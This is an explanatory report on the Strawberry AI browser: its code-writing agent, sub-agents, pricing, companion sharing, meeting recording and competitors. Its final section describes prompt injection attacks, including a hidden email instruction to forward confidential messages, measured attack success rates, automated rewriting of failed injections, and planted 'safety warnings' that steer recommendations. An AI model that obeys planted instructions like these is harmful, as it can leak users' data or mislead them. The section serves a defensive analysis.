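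If the companion writes code, it first studies one page for patterns. Every company is probably in the same kind of box in the page's HTML, the text that tells a browser how to build the page, and the address of the second page may end in "page=2". The model then writes a short program that opens all 20 pages and copies the name and link from every box into a table. Because the program does the copying, the model does about the same amount of work for 2,000 companies as for 200.

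Strawberry hasn't published the details of its method, but Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues describe a similar system in *WebLists* (2025). Their BardeenAgent records its actions as it works through the first item on a list, then turns the recording into a program that repeats those actions for every item on every page. If the details are on separate pages, the program collects all the links first and visits them in a second pass.

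Code works well for the directory because its pages are alike. Code is much less useful for the next step, finding the head of sales at each company, because the 200 companies' websites all look different. The companion has to read those pages, and it can save time by using sub-agents.

### Where each method fails

A redesigned page causes more trouble for code than for clicking, because a program looks only for the pattern in its instructions. If page 7 of the directory puts some companies in a different kind of box, the program may skip them without an error message. In *AutoRPA* (2026), generated programs beat a step-by-step agent on every type of task in MiniWoB++, a collection of small practice web pages, except the one in which layouts vary. A companion that writes a new program for each job runs less risk than one that reuses last month's, so the risk is greatest for routines and saved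 skills.

Clicking is also fragile because what a click does depends on the page. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) points out that agents have to combine many such small steps correctly. It cites CUGA, an IBM agent that completed 62% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, but only 35% of those that involved more than one site.

Where the code runs matters on sites that require a login, because a program has the user's access only if it uses the user's logged-in session. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen otherwise. ServiceNow, a system that companies use for internal IT requests, lets an administrator act as another user. An agent that wrote code sent the command to do this and received a success reply, but nothing changed, because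 the feature relies on the browser's cookies. The agent failed every task of this type, while an agent in the browser needed two clicks. Similarly, if the salesperson's session expires on page 9 of the directory, a careless program might read the login page twelve times and report that the last twelve pages list no companies.

Websites can also block automated visits. Code makes this more likely, since a program can request 20 pages in a few seconds, faster than any person browses. Clicking is slower and looks more like ordinary browsing, but sites can block it too. A blocked agent may get an error or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for telling people from programs. Since April, when a CAPTCHA holds up a task, Strawberry has shown it in a control panel where the user can solve it. Cloudflare's tool can pause for a person to log in, then continue with the same tabs and cookies.

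A program can run without errors and still produce wrong data. A clicking agent that misreads one company gets one row wrong, but a program that takes the parent company's name instead of the subsidiary's can make that mistake in 200 rows. BardeenAgent sometimes chose too broad a pattern and collected promotional links along with blog posts. On some sites, the "Next" button turned into "Previous" on the last page, so the developers made the program stop when rows repeated. Once the user spots a uniform mistake, though, a single change to the code can fix all 200 rows.

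Wrong code does more harm when it changes records than when it only reads them. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that direct changes to files and application data can have irreversible side effects. In their tests, Bechard and colleagues checked every request that changed data and found that unintended changes were rare, both for clicking and for code. Strawberry normally runs companions' code in a sandbox, but this doesn't protect a CRM that a companion has permission to edit.

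### Research on code and clicking

*WebLists* comes closest to the directory task. In 200 tasks, Bohra and colleagues had agents collect job adverts, blog posts and customer testimonials from 50 live company websites. BardeenAgent found 66% of the correct rows. Wilbur, the best page-by-page agent, found 31%, largely because it tended to stop too early. But 82% of the rows Wilbur returned were correct, compared with 72% of BardeenAgent's. OpenAI's Operator, which the team tried only on the job adverts, found 8% of them and took a median of nine minutes per website.

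Most of the *WebLists* team worked for Bardeen, which sells web automation. The models they used are now old, and newer ones would presumably score higher with either method. But a page-by-page agent still needs more model calls as the list grows.

Lu and colleagues let a more recent model, GPT-5.4, control a browser through code and compared its results with published scores for the same model clicking on screenshots. With code, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.1% on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. On 200 longer tasks, each combining several smaller ones, it rose from 33.5% to 77.5%, and on the hardest of these from 3.7% to 69.7%. These results make Strawberry's claim that its new agent is more reliable on longer jobs more plausible, although nobody has published such a test of Strawberry itself.

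Bechard and colleagues tested agents on 729 tasks in three business systems. Some agents clicked through the pages, and others wrote code that sent commands to the systems' APIs. The table gives each model's averages; the last column is calculated from their costs.

| Model | Success, clicking | Success, code | Cost per task, clicking | Cost per task, code | Saving with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
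| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 72.7% | $3.29 | $0.56 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 78.7% | $3.97 | $1.22 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 73.5% | $0.43 | $0.19 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 77.5% | $0.69 | $0.09 | 87% |

Only Gemini completed clearly more tasks with code, but all four models became much cheaper to run. The researchers work for ServiceNow, whose software supplied 330 of the tasks. Their result also depends on good APIs. A trade directory often has none, so a companion's code would have to extract the companies from ordinary web pages.

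*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), by Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, found a similar pattern in online shopping. The researchers built four test shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a certain processor. Agents that clicked took 291 seconds per task on average, while those that used a search index or the shops' programming interfaces took 50 to 62 seconds and gave more accurate answers. But clicking did slightly better than two of the three alternatives on vague requests, such as one for a keyboard "best suited for working with a laptop remotely", where an agent may need to look around first.

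Writing code doesn't guarantee a low cost, either. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes an agent that maps a website in advance and then writes a program for each task. It completed 91.2% of its test tasks, compared with 56.8% for a clicking agent. Anthropic's Claude Code completed 82.7%, but its model read 14 to 22 times as much text as ActionEngine's. Mapping a site also adds a cost, which the agent recovers only by working on that site repeatedly. *AutoRPA* reports that its generated programs recover their initial cost after about four runs.

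Strawberry's companions can click, write code and use connected apps, so their results depend heavily on how well they choose between these methods. In one of Bechard and colleagues' tests, having both code and the browser available helped an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 81.4% of tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, having both didn't improve the success rate and more than tripled the cost compared with code alone. In ServiceNow, the Sonnet agent used the browser for 82% of its actions, even though it was instructed to prefer code for handling data. It sometimes took 30 to 50 steps to set filters that code could have set in a few. Strawberry hasn't published figures on how its companions choose.

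### Plans, modes and work traces

Agent 2.0 also changed how companions organise long tasks. According to Strawberry's *plans and todos*, a companion keeps a separate plan for each chat in a text file called PLAN.md. The file lists the steps and marks each as pending, in progress or completed, and the chat shows their current status. For the salesperson, the steps might be to collect the directory, research the companies in batches and merge the results. The companion updates the file itself, so "completed" means only that the companion considers the step done.

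The release introduced three chat modes. In Plan mode, the companion researches and thinks before it acts. Smart mode uses the most capable model for hard tasks, and Fast mode is for quick lookups that should use few credits. The salesperson might use Plan to decide which columns the table needs, and Fast to look up one missing phone number.

The companion may start work after planning without waiting for approval. In its documentation, Strawberry advises users who want a pause to tell the companion explicitly not to start until they approve the plan. It has since added an experimental Brainstorm setting, off by default, that delays the work while the user and companion discuss it.

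The work trace also shows file operations and progress through the plan, and each sub-agent can have its own trace. This partly meets the tester's October 2025 request to follow the agent's steps. Strawberry's *Agent runs* tells users to review the trace before relying on a file a companion has made.

Code makes a trace shorter but harder for Strawberry's intended users to check. A salesperson can follow 20 entries that each record the companion opening a page and copying ten companies. A program that does all of this may appear as one entry, and a mistake in it could be a single wrong word in a language the salesperson doesn't read. Comparing a few rows of the output with the directory is probably a better check than reading the code.

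The plan file and trace also help when something interrupts the work. If the app restarts while sub-agents are running, a banner lists them, and the user can continue them with "Resume All". On a Mac, a "Stay Awake" setting keeps the computer from sleeping during a long job.

Strawberry recommends checking the context before resuming a task, especially if it involved logins or an outside app. For example, a sub-agent might save a new contact, Eva Lind, in the CRM just before the restart but not mark the step as completed. If it repeats the step, the CRM may end up with two entries for her.

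In August, the company made chats available on all of a user's computers. It also moved websites opened by companions from the tab bar into the chat, which helps when several sub-agents open pages at once.

### 200 companies and ten sub-agents

Strawberry's research feature already divided work between a "chief" agent and smaller ones in April 2025, so sub-agents were less new than the release notes suggest. In the current version, each sub-agent can have its own plan file. The documentation's example is a market study with separate sub-agents for competitors, prices, customer reviews and checking sources.

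The salesperson's task is easier to divide, because each sub-agent can do the same work for a different batch of companies. Suppose, for illustration, that a companion needs three minutes to read a company's website and find its head of sales, and that the salesperson then checks 20 of the 200 rows at two minutes each.

| Stage | One companion, in sequence | Ten sub-agents, 20 companies each |
|---|---|---|
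| Dividing the list | None | 5 minutes |
| Research | 600 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Merging the results | None | 15 minutes |
| Checking 20 rows | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Total | 640 minutes | 120 minutes |

The research is ten times as fast, but the whole job is only about five times as fast. If the salesperson checks all 200 rows, checking takes 400 minutes either way, so the totals become 1,000 and 480 minutes, and the job is only about twice as fast. Merging also can't start until the slowest sub-agent finishes. If the websites in one batch are awkward and take five minutes each, merging can't start for 100 minutes.

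Merging the ten tables involves reconciling inconsistent wording and removing duplicates. One sub-agent may write "Head of Sales" and another "Sales Director" for the same job, or two may list the same person because the companies they cover share an owner. Clear rules in the original request reduce these problems, but each sub-agent still interprets the rules separately.

The check of 20 rows is also fairly weak. If ten of the 200 rows are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a one in three chance of missing all of them. Checking two rows from each sub-agent's batch is better, because it would at least expose a sub-agent that had misunderstood the whole task.

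More agents don't necessarily solve this. Lu and colleagues added one agent to plan each task and another to verify the result. The extra agents didn't improve results on a set of desktop tasks, and they raised the median number of steps from 73 to 137 with GPT-5.5 and from 101 to 151 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The planning agent often struggled to write accurate criteria for success, and the models already checked their own work. The study tested extra supervision on single tasks, so it isn't evidence against dividing a long list, but it is a reason to doubt that a checking sub-agent can replace the salesperson.

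Sub-agents save time but not credits. If each company uses 10 credits, again an illustrative figure, the research uses 2,000 whether one agent does it or ten. Each of the ten sub-agents also has to read the instructions, and merging their results requires further model calls. Strawberry's *credits usage* therefore recommends a small sample before any large job. Five companies would be enough to show whether the companion understands what counts as a head of sales.

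### The claim of 70% lower credit use

In one version of its release history, Strawberry dates the rebuilt agent to 17 July 2026, as Beta 0.1.18, and reports "a 70% reduction in credit usage across chats". In a later version, it lists the rebuild under 26 May, as Beta 0.1.0, and says only that the agent is "generally cheaper on credits".

The company hasn't explained either change. The May date fits better with its documentation, which described sub-agents and plan files by 20 June. The company may have removed the percentage as a correction, or just dropped it while shortening the text.

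Strawberry doesn't specify in either version which tasks it measured, over what period, or with which models. That makes "across chats" hard to interpret, because average use could fall for reasons other than a more efficient agent. In the same release, companions on free plans began adjusting how they work to suit the user's credit balance. Strawberry's *Credit troubleshooting* explains that they may complete a smaller version of a large task first. Users who switched to Fast mode would also have lowered the average.

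Average credit use can even fall while each result takes more credits. Suppose the old agent used 100 credits to find 200 companies, and the new one uses 30 credits but finds only 50. Credit use has fallen by 70%, but each company now takes 0.6 credits instead of 0.5. In *WebLists*, by contrast, BardeenAgent cost more per task than Wilbur, 44 cents compared with 29, but found so many more correct rows that each one cost 1.1 cents instead of 4.6.

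Still, a 70% saving is believable for some tasks. Bechard and colleagues' costs imply that writing code instead of clicking saves 56% to 87%. In desktop tests by Lu and colleagues, the cost per task fell from $16.10 to about $10 with GPT-5.5, and from $13.90 to $4.40 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The second drop is 68%, but it would have been 59% without a price cut by OpenAI.

Some of Strawberry's saving could also come from skills, which the company says began to improve themselves in the same release. Bechard and colleagues tested something similar by letting an agent save notes on what it learned. In ServiceNow, the agent's cost per task fell by 44% and its success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points. In GitLab, a system for software projects that was already familiar to the model, the cost rose slightly.

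These savings vary too much between models and tasks for a single percentage to predict a customer's bill. In the July notes, Strawberry warned users that their usage patterns would change and advised them to watch their balance. To support the figure, Strawberry would need to run the old and new agents on the same tasks with the same model, and publish the credits each used per correct result.

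## Version 1.0, October 2026: what was new and what competitors offered

Strawberry took its browser out of beta on 26 October 2026, presenting version 1.0 as a way for a team to share what its best AI user has learned. Stanciuc quoted Maddock's complaint that a person who is great with Claude "keeps all of it on their own laptop". If the salesperson in the Tallby example has spent a month teaching a companion to research customers, write to them and update the CRM, colleagues should be able to use that companion without repeating the teaching.

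### Old and new features

Stanciuc called this kind of sharing the biggest change in version 1.0 and also listed meeting recording as new. According to Strawberry's release notes, both features existed before that version, as did others mentioned in the launch coverage.

| Feature in the launch coverage | First release to include it |
|---|---|
| Sharing a companion with colleagues | 17 November 2025 |
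| Tasks that start on a schedule or after a new email | 15 March 2026 |
| Several sub-agents working at once | 26 May 2026 |
| Recording of video meetings | 26 May 2026 |

An earlier version of the notes dates the last two to 17 July, still three months before 1.0. In November 2025, Strawberry was already recommending sharing so that colleagues could benefit from "the workflows and expertise you've built". Maddock made much the same argument a year later.

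The company lists two new features in its summary of version 1.0. Users can design how their companions look, and the companions have a "plaza" where they spend time between jobs. The rest of the announcement is a short film, a thank-you and a history of the product. Neither feature seems to affect how a companion works, so the new version number is mainly a sign that the company considers the browser ready to sell.

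People who had last used Strawberry in the summer would have noticed three updates from earlier in October more than version 1.0 itself. The company rearranged the chat and sidebar, created a new place for files, and added tasks that run once. On 21 October it added WhatsApp, a new everyday chat mode, and routines that "only run when it matters". The company doesn't explain that phrase in its summary, but skipping runs when there is nothing to do would save credits.

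### Prices and credits

The browser has a free plan and three paid ones, named after kinds of employment. Strawberry's *Pricing* page from late November lists smaller allowances for most plans than the company's August fact page did.

| Plan | August: price per month | August: credits | Late November: price per month | Late November: credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 2,000 | $0 | 500 |
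| Intern | $20 | 8,000 | $20 | 6,000 |
| Part-Time | $100 | 30,000 | $85 | 25,000 |
| Full-Time | $250 | 75,000 | $250 | 75,000 |

Stanciuc reported a free plan and a starting price of $20, which fits both price lists, so the change may have come before or after the launch. It matters most to people trying the browser for free. At the illustrative 10 credits per company used earlier, the free plan covered all 200 companies on the salesperson's list in August but only 50 by late November.

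All three paid plans now cost about $3.30 to $3.40 per 1,000 credits, so a bigger plan brings no real discount. Extra credits cost $10 per 1,000. An Intern subscriber who needs 8,000 credits a month therefore pays $40, up from $20 in August. Above 12,500 credits a month, Part-Time is cheaper than Intern with extra credits. Plan credits expire each month, but extra credits carry over.

Paying customers can also choose between AI models, use an "Expert mode" and get priority at busy times. The company chooses the models for free users.

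In May, Strawberry's price list had the Part-Time plan taking over 15 to 20 hours of work a week and the Full-Time plan more than 40. The November list contains no hours, although Strawberry compares Full-Time there to "a few new hires". *Pricing plans*, a page in Strawberry's documentation, warns that credits don't guarantee any number of work hours because usage depends on the task and the model.

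Teams buy seats and can share a pool of prepaid credits. Owners and admins can top up the pool or set automatic refills with a monthly limit. When a team's credits run out, Strawberry automatically uses the paid credits in the member's personal account, but not the free allowance. An employee who bought extra credits for private use could therefore pay for the employer's research. If no credits remain anywhere, the work pauses.

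### How sharing works

To share a companion, its owner opens its settings, clicks "Share Companion" and chooses another Strawberry user, particular colleagues or the whole team. If the owner shares it with a teammate by email, the teammate can open it immediately, but someone outside the team may have to accept it first.

The recipient gets access to the companion's folder, which Strawberry keeps in sync between them, and then starts a new chat. The folder's contents largely determine what the recipient receives.

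| Part of the owner's setup | Does a colleague receive it? |
|---|---|
| The companion's instructions, own memory and own skills | Yes |
| Chat history | No |
| Global skills, and memory shared by all the owner's companions | Probably not, because they belong to the owner's profile |
| Routines | Unclear: the documentation doesn't list them, but the company advertises shared routines |
| Connected accounts, such as Gmail | Unclear: the company's pages disagree |

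It is easy to overlook that sharing a companion does not share global skills. If the Tallby recruiter saved "Candidate search" as a global skill and then shared the recruitment companion, a colleague would get the job criteria but not the steps for checking candidates. To include those steps, the recruiter would have to move the skill into the companion's own folder before sharing it.

The disagreement about connected accounts could have worse results. Strawberry's documentation describes app connections as part of a user's own account and doesn't list them among the things that sharing passes on. But Strawberry's *ChatGPT agent alternative*, a sales page, claims that a companion handed to a colleague "carries its memory, its skills, its connected accounts and its permission settings". The colleague's companion would send email from the colleague's own address if the documentation is right,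 but might send it from the owner's if the sales page is right. The documentation is more detailed and probably more reliable, but a team should test this with a harmless account before sharing a companion that can send messages.

Anyone who receives a shared companion can edit its settings, memory and skills until the owner stops sharing it, and the company's documentation mentions no read-only option. Strawberry's *Companions* page already included a warning about recipients' editing access in July.

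Suppose the Tallby salesperson shares a companion with nine colleagues. If one who sells only to hospitals changes the description of an ideal customer to suit hospitals, the other nine people get worse leads. Companions also save preferences themselves, so a remark in one person's chat could presumably become a memory that affects the whole team, without anyone editing a file.

The same mechanism makes chats less private. Colleagues can't read the salesperson's conversation with the companion, but they can read a memory the companion saved from it, such as a note that a customer is about to run out of money. Strawberry's *Security and control* advises users to keep sensitive files and private instructions out of any companion they plan to share widely.

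Strawberry advertises more control than this on its page for teams. It says admins can decide who may edit shared agents, and that skills have a version history, which would help a team undo a bad edit. But the documentation on team roles gives admins authority over members, seats and payments, and doesn't mention companions. Until the company explains the difference, it is safer to assume everyone can edit them.

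A team can reduce the risk by keeping reference material outside a companion's memory. Strawberry's *Team shared files* describes a common workspace for material such as customer notes and sales documents. Members can edit those files too, but a document called "Ideal customers" is easier to find and check than a line in memory. The company also suggests asking companions to name the team files they used, so that a reader can trace a strange result to an outdated document.

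The folder leaves out some of what makes a person good with AI. The salesperson has seen the companion fail and knows which answers to check, but a new colleague sees only a tidy list of leads. Writing the companion's weak points into the skill would help more than sharing the companion alone.

### Recording a meeting without a bot

Many meeting recorders send a bot that joins the call as an extra participant and receives the sound. Strawberry records on the user's own computer instead. It captures the user's voice through the microphone and the other participants' voices from system audio, the sound the computer plays through its speakers or headphones.

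Strawberry offers three ways to start recording a meeting. The browser can offer to record when it recognises the address of a meeting page, it can show a reminder for a meeting in Google Calendar, or the user can click "Start meeting". A small floating control then shows the sound level and has buttons to pause and stop. The feature works with Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet, and with in-person meetings using only the microphone.

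On a Mac, the user first has to allow access to the microphone and to screen and system audio, and then restart the browser. Windows requires permission only for the microphone. If a Mac user wears headphones and hasn't allowed access to screen and system audio, the transcript will probably contain only one side of the conversation.

After the call, the companion turns the transcript into a summary and a list of tasks. Suppose Eva Lind asks for a price for 40 users and suggests meeting again on Thursday. The companion can draft an email with the price, prepare an update to Tallby's CRM entry and propose a meeting time. The salesperson approves each message before it goes out.

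Recording on the user's computer has drawbacks. The computer has to stay in the call, while a bot can remain after the user leaves. Muting Zoom stops it from sending the user's voice but doesn't normally stop another program from using the microphone, so an aside to a colleague could end up in the transcript. Remote speakers are also harder to tell apart when their voices arrive in one stream. The company added speaker recognition on 21 October but has published no accuracy figures.

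Since the November update, the browser prompts the user at the end of a scheduled meeting to choose whether to continue recording, and keeps recording until they respond. Previously it counted down and stopped. The change prevents it from cutting off a call that runs late, but if the user has already left the desk, it may continue recording whatever people say in the room.

No bot appears in the list of participants, so Eva Lind won't know about the recording unless the salesperson tells her. In many places, the law also requires her consent.

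Strawberry also says on its meetings page that the "transcript stays on your device". The same page offers transcripts that a whole team can read, so this can't always be true. The company says in a security notice that it may share information from chats and companions' research with its AI partners.

### What competitors offered in late 2026

OpenAI had recently withdrawn two products that did similar work. It shut down its Atlas browser in August and moved the idea into a Work mode with a built-in browser, according to The Next Web's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026). It also ended ChatGPT agent, a mode that carried out tasks on websites. On a help page cited by Strawberry, OpenAI directs former users to ChatGPT Work for long tasks and to the cloud browser for tasks on websites.

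The end of Atlas removed a direct competitor to Strawberry, but it also suggests that persuading people to change their main browser is difficult even for a large company. OpenAI could promote Atlas to every ChatGPT user, far more people than Strawberry can reach, and still decided to put the browser inside another app.

Anthropic did something similar in late August, when it added a browser to Claude Cowork, its app for office tasks, and switched it on by default for paying users. The Next Web quoted the company as saying that many web tasks "don't need your browser, just a browser". At launch, this browser could access a user's accounts only if the user signed in by hand, but Anthropic now also lets people copy their cookies into it. Anthropic also has a Chrome extension for work in accounts that are already open, and its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists the extension for every paid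 plan.

A salesperson who pays for Claude can therefore look up Tallby in the built-in browser and update the CRM through the extension, without leaving Chrome. Strawberry's advantage over this is small for one person doing one task, but larger for someone who wants bookmarks, scheduled tasks, meeting notes and several companions in one place.

Google has built its Gemini assistant into Chrome. The Next Web cites an estimate by the analytics company Statcounter that Chrome accounts for close to 70% of the world's web traffic. Most office workers could therefore try Gemini without installing anything or moving their passwords, whereas Strawberry has to offer enough to make switching browsers worthwhile.

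Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, is a separate browser, like Strawberry. In its August comparison, Strawberry describes Comet as a research tool whose assistant acts on the pages a user has open, with limited app connections and scheduling. It also marks all three rivals "Not documented" on whether they ask for approval, and gives itself a "Yes" in every column. Strawberry calls the entries good-faith summaries, but it chose the columns, so the Comet entries are worth checking against Perplexity's own documentation.

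Maddock also wants to compete with personal assistants. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Strawberry-Browser*, published three days after the launch, names Meta's Muse and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Stanciuc placed Strawberry between assistants like Muse and general chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Strawberry's clearest difference from Muse is its focus on colleagues who do the same kind of work, since people who want help with their own errands have less use for a shared customer file or a team bill.

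Polar, another startup, has almost the same aim as Strawberry. In July, Pal (2026) reported in *Former Perplexity engineer launches new Polar AI browser* that the company had raised $5.7 million for a browser that automates workplace tasks. That is close to Strawberry's $6 million. Pal saw Polar as part of a general shift from AI search to agents that act in the browser. If that is right, the two startups will probably have more competitors.

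LastBrowser, a free, open-source competitor from Innsbruck, appeared a week after Strawberry 1.0 and runs on Windows and Linux. *LastBrowser launches open-source browser with Sidekick* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the browser's assistant can by default see only the text a user selects and the page's title and address. The user can allow it to read a full page, but the permission soon expires. These limits would suit someone who wants help with a confidential document, but they make much less sense for the Tallby task, where the agent has to read one page after another.

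### What teams can share elsewhere

Maddock's claim that expertise with Claude stays on one laptop was only partly true in late 2026. Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* explains how users of its team plans can share a conversation with colleagues. The colleagues see the chat as it was when it was shared, and later messages appear only if the owner updates it. OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business* describes conversation links that work similarly within a company, while each member's other chats stay private.

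A colleague can read a shared chat to see how the salesperson asked for the list of companies and which corrections helped, but still has to repeat the work. A shared Strawberry companion is more convenient because it includes the instructions and memory, so it can start on a new list immediately.

Strawberry didn't invent this either. In 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, shareable versions of its chatbot with saved instructions and files. Raycast's *Shared features* describes agents that give a whole team the same instructions, model and tools. Colleagues can also copy a skill made in the open format.

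Strawberry's new feature is the combination of companions that have shared memory and skills with a browser where each colleague is already signed in to the CRM. Competitors already have most of the separate parts, so one of them could probably build something similar quickly.

The frozen copy in Claude also has an advantage over Strawberry's shared folder, because nobody can change it by accident. A team whose hiring procedure has to treat every candidate alike may well prefer a version that changes only when one responsible person updates it.

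### Buying models from competitors

Strawberry buys from the large AI companies it competes with. If a companion used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the default model from February, to research Tallby, Anthropic earned money from the task. Anthropic also sells Cowork, which can do much of the same research.

This arrangement puts pressure on prices because Strawberry has to pay for each model call and cover its own other costs, while a company that owns its model can charge itself less. At the average costs that Bechard and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $20 subscription would cover about 36 business tasks done with code but only six done by clicking, with nothing left for Strawberry. Strawberry's tasks and discounts may be quite different, and newer models may be cheaper. Still, the comparison helps explain why the company rebuilt its agent to write code, and perhaps why it later reduced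 the credits in its cheaper plans.

Suppliers can also change their terms. In May 2026, the code editor company Zed reported that Anthropic would start billing some agent use separately from its subscriptions in June (Zed, 2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, was letting people use their ChatGPT subscriptions inside other companies' products, including Zed's. A small company that had based its plans on either policy would have had little influence over it.

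Strawberry now relies on OpenAI's more generous policy. Users with personal plans could already connect a ChatGPT subscription and use it for chats, and the 16 November update extended this to team members. When someone runs low on credits, the browser offers to connect their ChatGPT subscription.

Docker's *ChatGPT (OpenAI account)* explains how such a connection works in another product. The user signs in with an OpenAI account, and the product sends its requests to OpenAI under that account. Usage counts towards the user's subscription, so the product's maker doesn't have to pay for each request. BrowserOS's *ChatGPT Pro OAuth* describes the same option in a competing AI browser, so the option isn't unique to Strawberry.

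The offer can be very good value for customers because every plan, even the free one, includes the connection. A salesperson who already pays for ChatGPT could keep working after using up the 500 free credits. Strawberry doesn't pay for the model in those chats, but that person has one less reason to buy credits. The more customers do this, the more the company has to earn from something else, such as features for teams.

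It also means the salesperson has a paid OpenAI account that includes competing tools for web tasks, and Strawberry depends on OpenAI to keep the connection open. An employer has to decide which accounts employees may connect. OpenAI says it excludes data in its Business workspaces from training by default, but an employee might connect a personal subscription instead.

Strawberry has some protection because it can switch to another model when one becomes expensive or fails, and its companions keep their memory and skills. Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to offer each other's models, so a customer who wants to choose between them may prefer an independent browser. But being able to switch protects Strawberry only while at least one good supplier will sell to it on reasonable terms.

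## Permissions and prompt injection: how control over companions changed in 2026

When version 1.0 launched, Stanciuc reported that, according to the company, companions pause before they send emails, publish posts or change records. Whether they do depends on settings that Strawberry changed several times in 2026, and on permissions the user may have saved months earlier. The pause gives users a chance to catch ordinary mistakes, such as a message to the wrong customer. It is also one of the last protections against instructions planted in a page or email that the companion reads.

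### Why text on a page can work as an instruction

When a companion answers an email for a salesperson, the model receives the email and the salesperson's request as parts of one input. Labels can mark where each part begins, but they are input too, and the model has only learned in training to give some parts more weight than others. An ordinary database has less of this problem because it can store whatever a person types in a "Notes" field without interpreting it, whereas a language model has to interpret the email to answer it. A request in the email aimed at the model can look much like one aimed at the salesperson.

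Strawberry describes the problem in similar terms and admits that no general-purpose defence removes it. According to the company, companions treat the content of pages, files, transcripts and tools as untrusted data. If that content looks like an instruction, the companion should flag it and continue with the user's request. This only works if the model detects the instruction, which a good attack makes difficult.

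Anthropic gives an example close to the work Strawberry's companions do. A user asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a supplier, contains instructions in white text that the user can't see, directing the agent to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. If the attack works, the agent forwards the messages while the user waits for the drafts.

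Anthropic says browser agents are especially exposed to prompt injection because hostile text can arrive through any page, advertisement or embedded document, and because an agent that obeys it can take many actions, such as filling in forms and downloading files. A companion can also use the accounts a salesperson is logged in to, including the CRM.

### Measured attack rates since 2025

Published success rates for these attacks range from zero to 100%, largely because the tests give the attacker very different chances.

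Anthropic's late-2025 figures for its Chrome extension come from an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the extension's improved safeguards. Anthropic still called a 1% success rate a "meaningful risk". At that rate, if agents at 10,000 companies read the same hostile email, the attack would succeed at about 100 of them.

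Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported test results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed every time.

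Other tests found much stronger resistance. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested handwritten attacks on multi-step web tasks. None of 140 attempts worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6% given the sample size. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

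Saban's result is encouraging for Strawberry because Sonnet 4.6 became the default model for companions in February. But in a related test of coding agents, the same models obeyed hostile instructions hidden in skills up to 100% of the time. Companions use skills too, and anyone who receives a shared companion can edit them. An attacker who took over one colleague's account might therefore be able to alter instructions for the whole team.

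A larger study, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that tests with fixed attacks understate the risk. Its dataset has 38,675 pairs of web pages, each consisting of a page with an injection and the same page without it. Most of the injections came from live websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026, so people are already planting such text. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which makes Comet.

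The original injections succeeded in only a few percent of tasks. The researchers then had a program rewrite each failed injection and try again. It ran the agent in a sandbox with invented private data, examined why the attack had failed, and changed the text's wording, formatting or position. The rewritten injections succeeded in 78.79% of cases on average across the agents, and in up to 95.41%. A real attacker usually can't watch a victim's agent but can practise on another copy of the same product, and Strawberry is free to download.

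Chen and colleagues also found that some models detected an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection during a task. Detectors also raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring general model, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. If a companion read one page for each of the 200 companies on the salesperson's list, that rate would produce close to 30 false alarms. A small detector that the researchers trained wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of harmless pages, though its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages.

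An attack can also look like a safety warning instead of a command. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) compared this kind of attack with an ordinary injected instruction. The researchers planted the text in a review page on a website they controlled, asked four browser agents for a recommendation, and ran each attack 20 times per agent. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent chose the attacker's listing.

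| Browser agent | Text in the form of a safety warning | Ordinary injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

The test covered one page and one kind of task, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the attack didn't require the companion to send an email or change a record, which is a problem for a design that relies on approval. Strawberry's *Is it safe to let AI use my browser?* argues that acting is usually more dangerous than reading, because people can correct a wrong summary, but they can do so only if they notice the error. If planted text makes a companion recommend one supplier over nine better ones, no approval request appears, and the user has to read the sources to discover the mistake.

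### Strawberry's controls from March to November

Strawberry's safeguard in 2025 relied largely on the agent's own judgement, which a prompt injection might mislead. In 2026, the company gave users more settings, though several releases also made approval easier to skip.

The first addition, which Strawberry announced in its release notes of 5 March, was an eight-second countdown before a companion took a sensitive action, such as sending an email or deleting a record. The user could cancel the action during the countdown. It appeared only for apps in which the user had turned off "always ask before acting", and it restored a little of that protection if the user was watching the screen. The company doesn't mention the countdown in its later documentation on permissions, so it is unclear whether it still appears.

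Ten days later, the company introduced routines, which often run unattended. In the same release, Strawberry reported "stronger handling of content from websites you visit", but did not explain what had changed.

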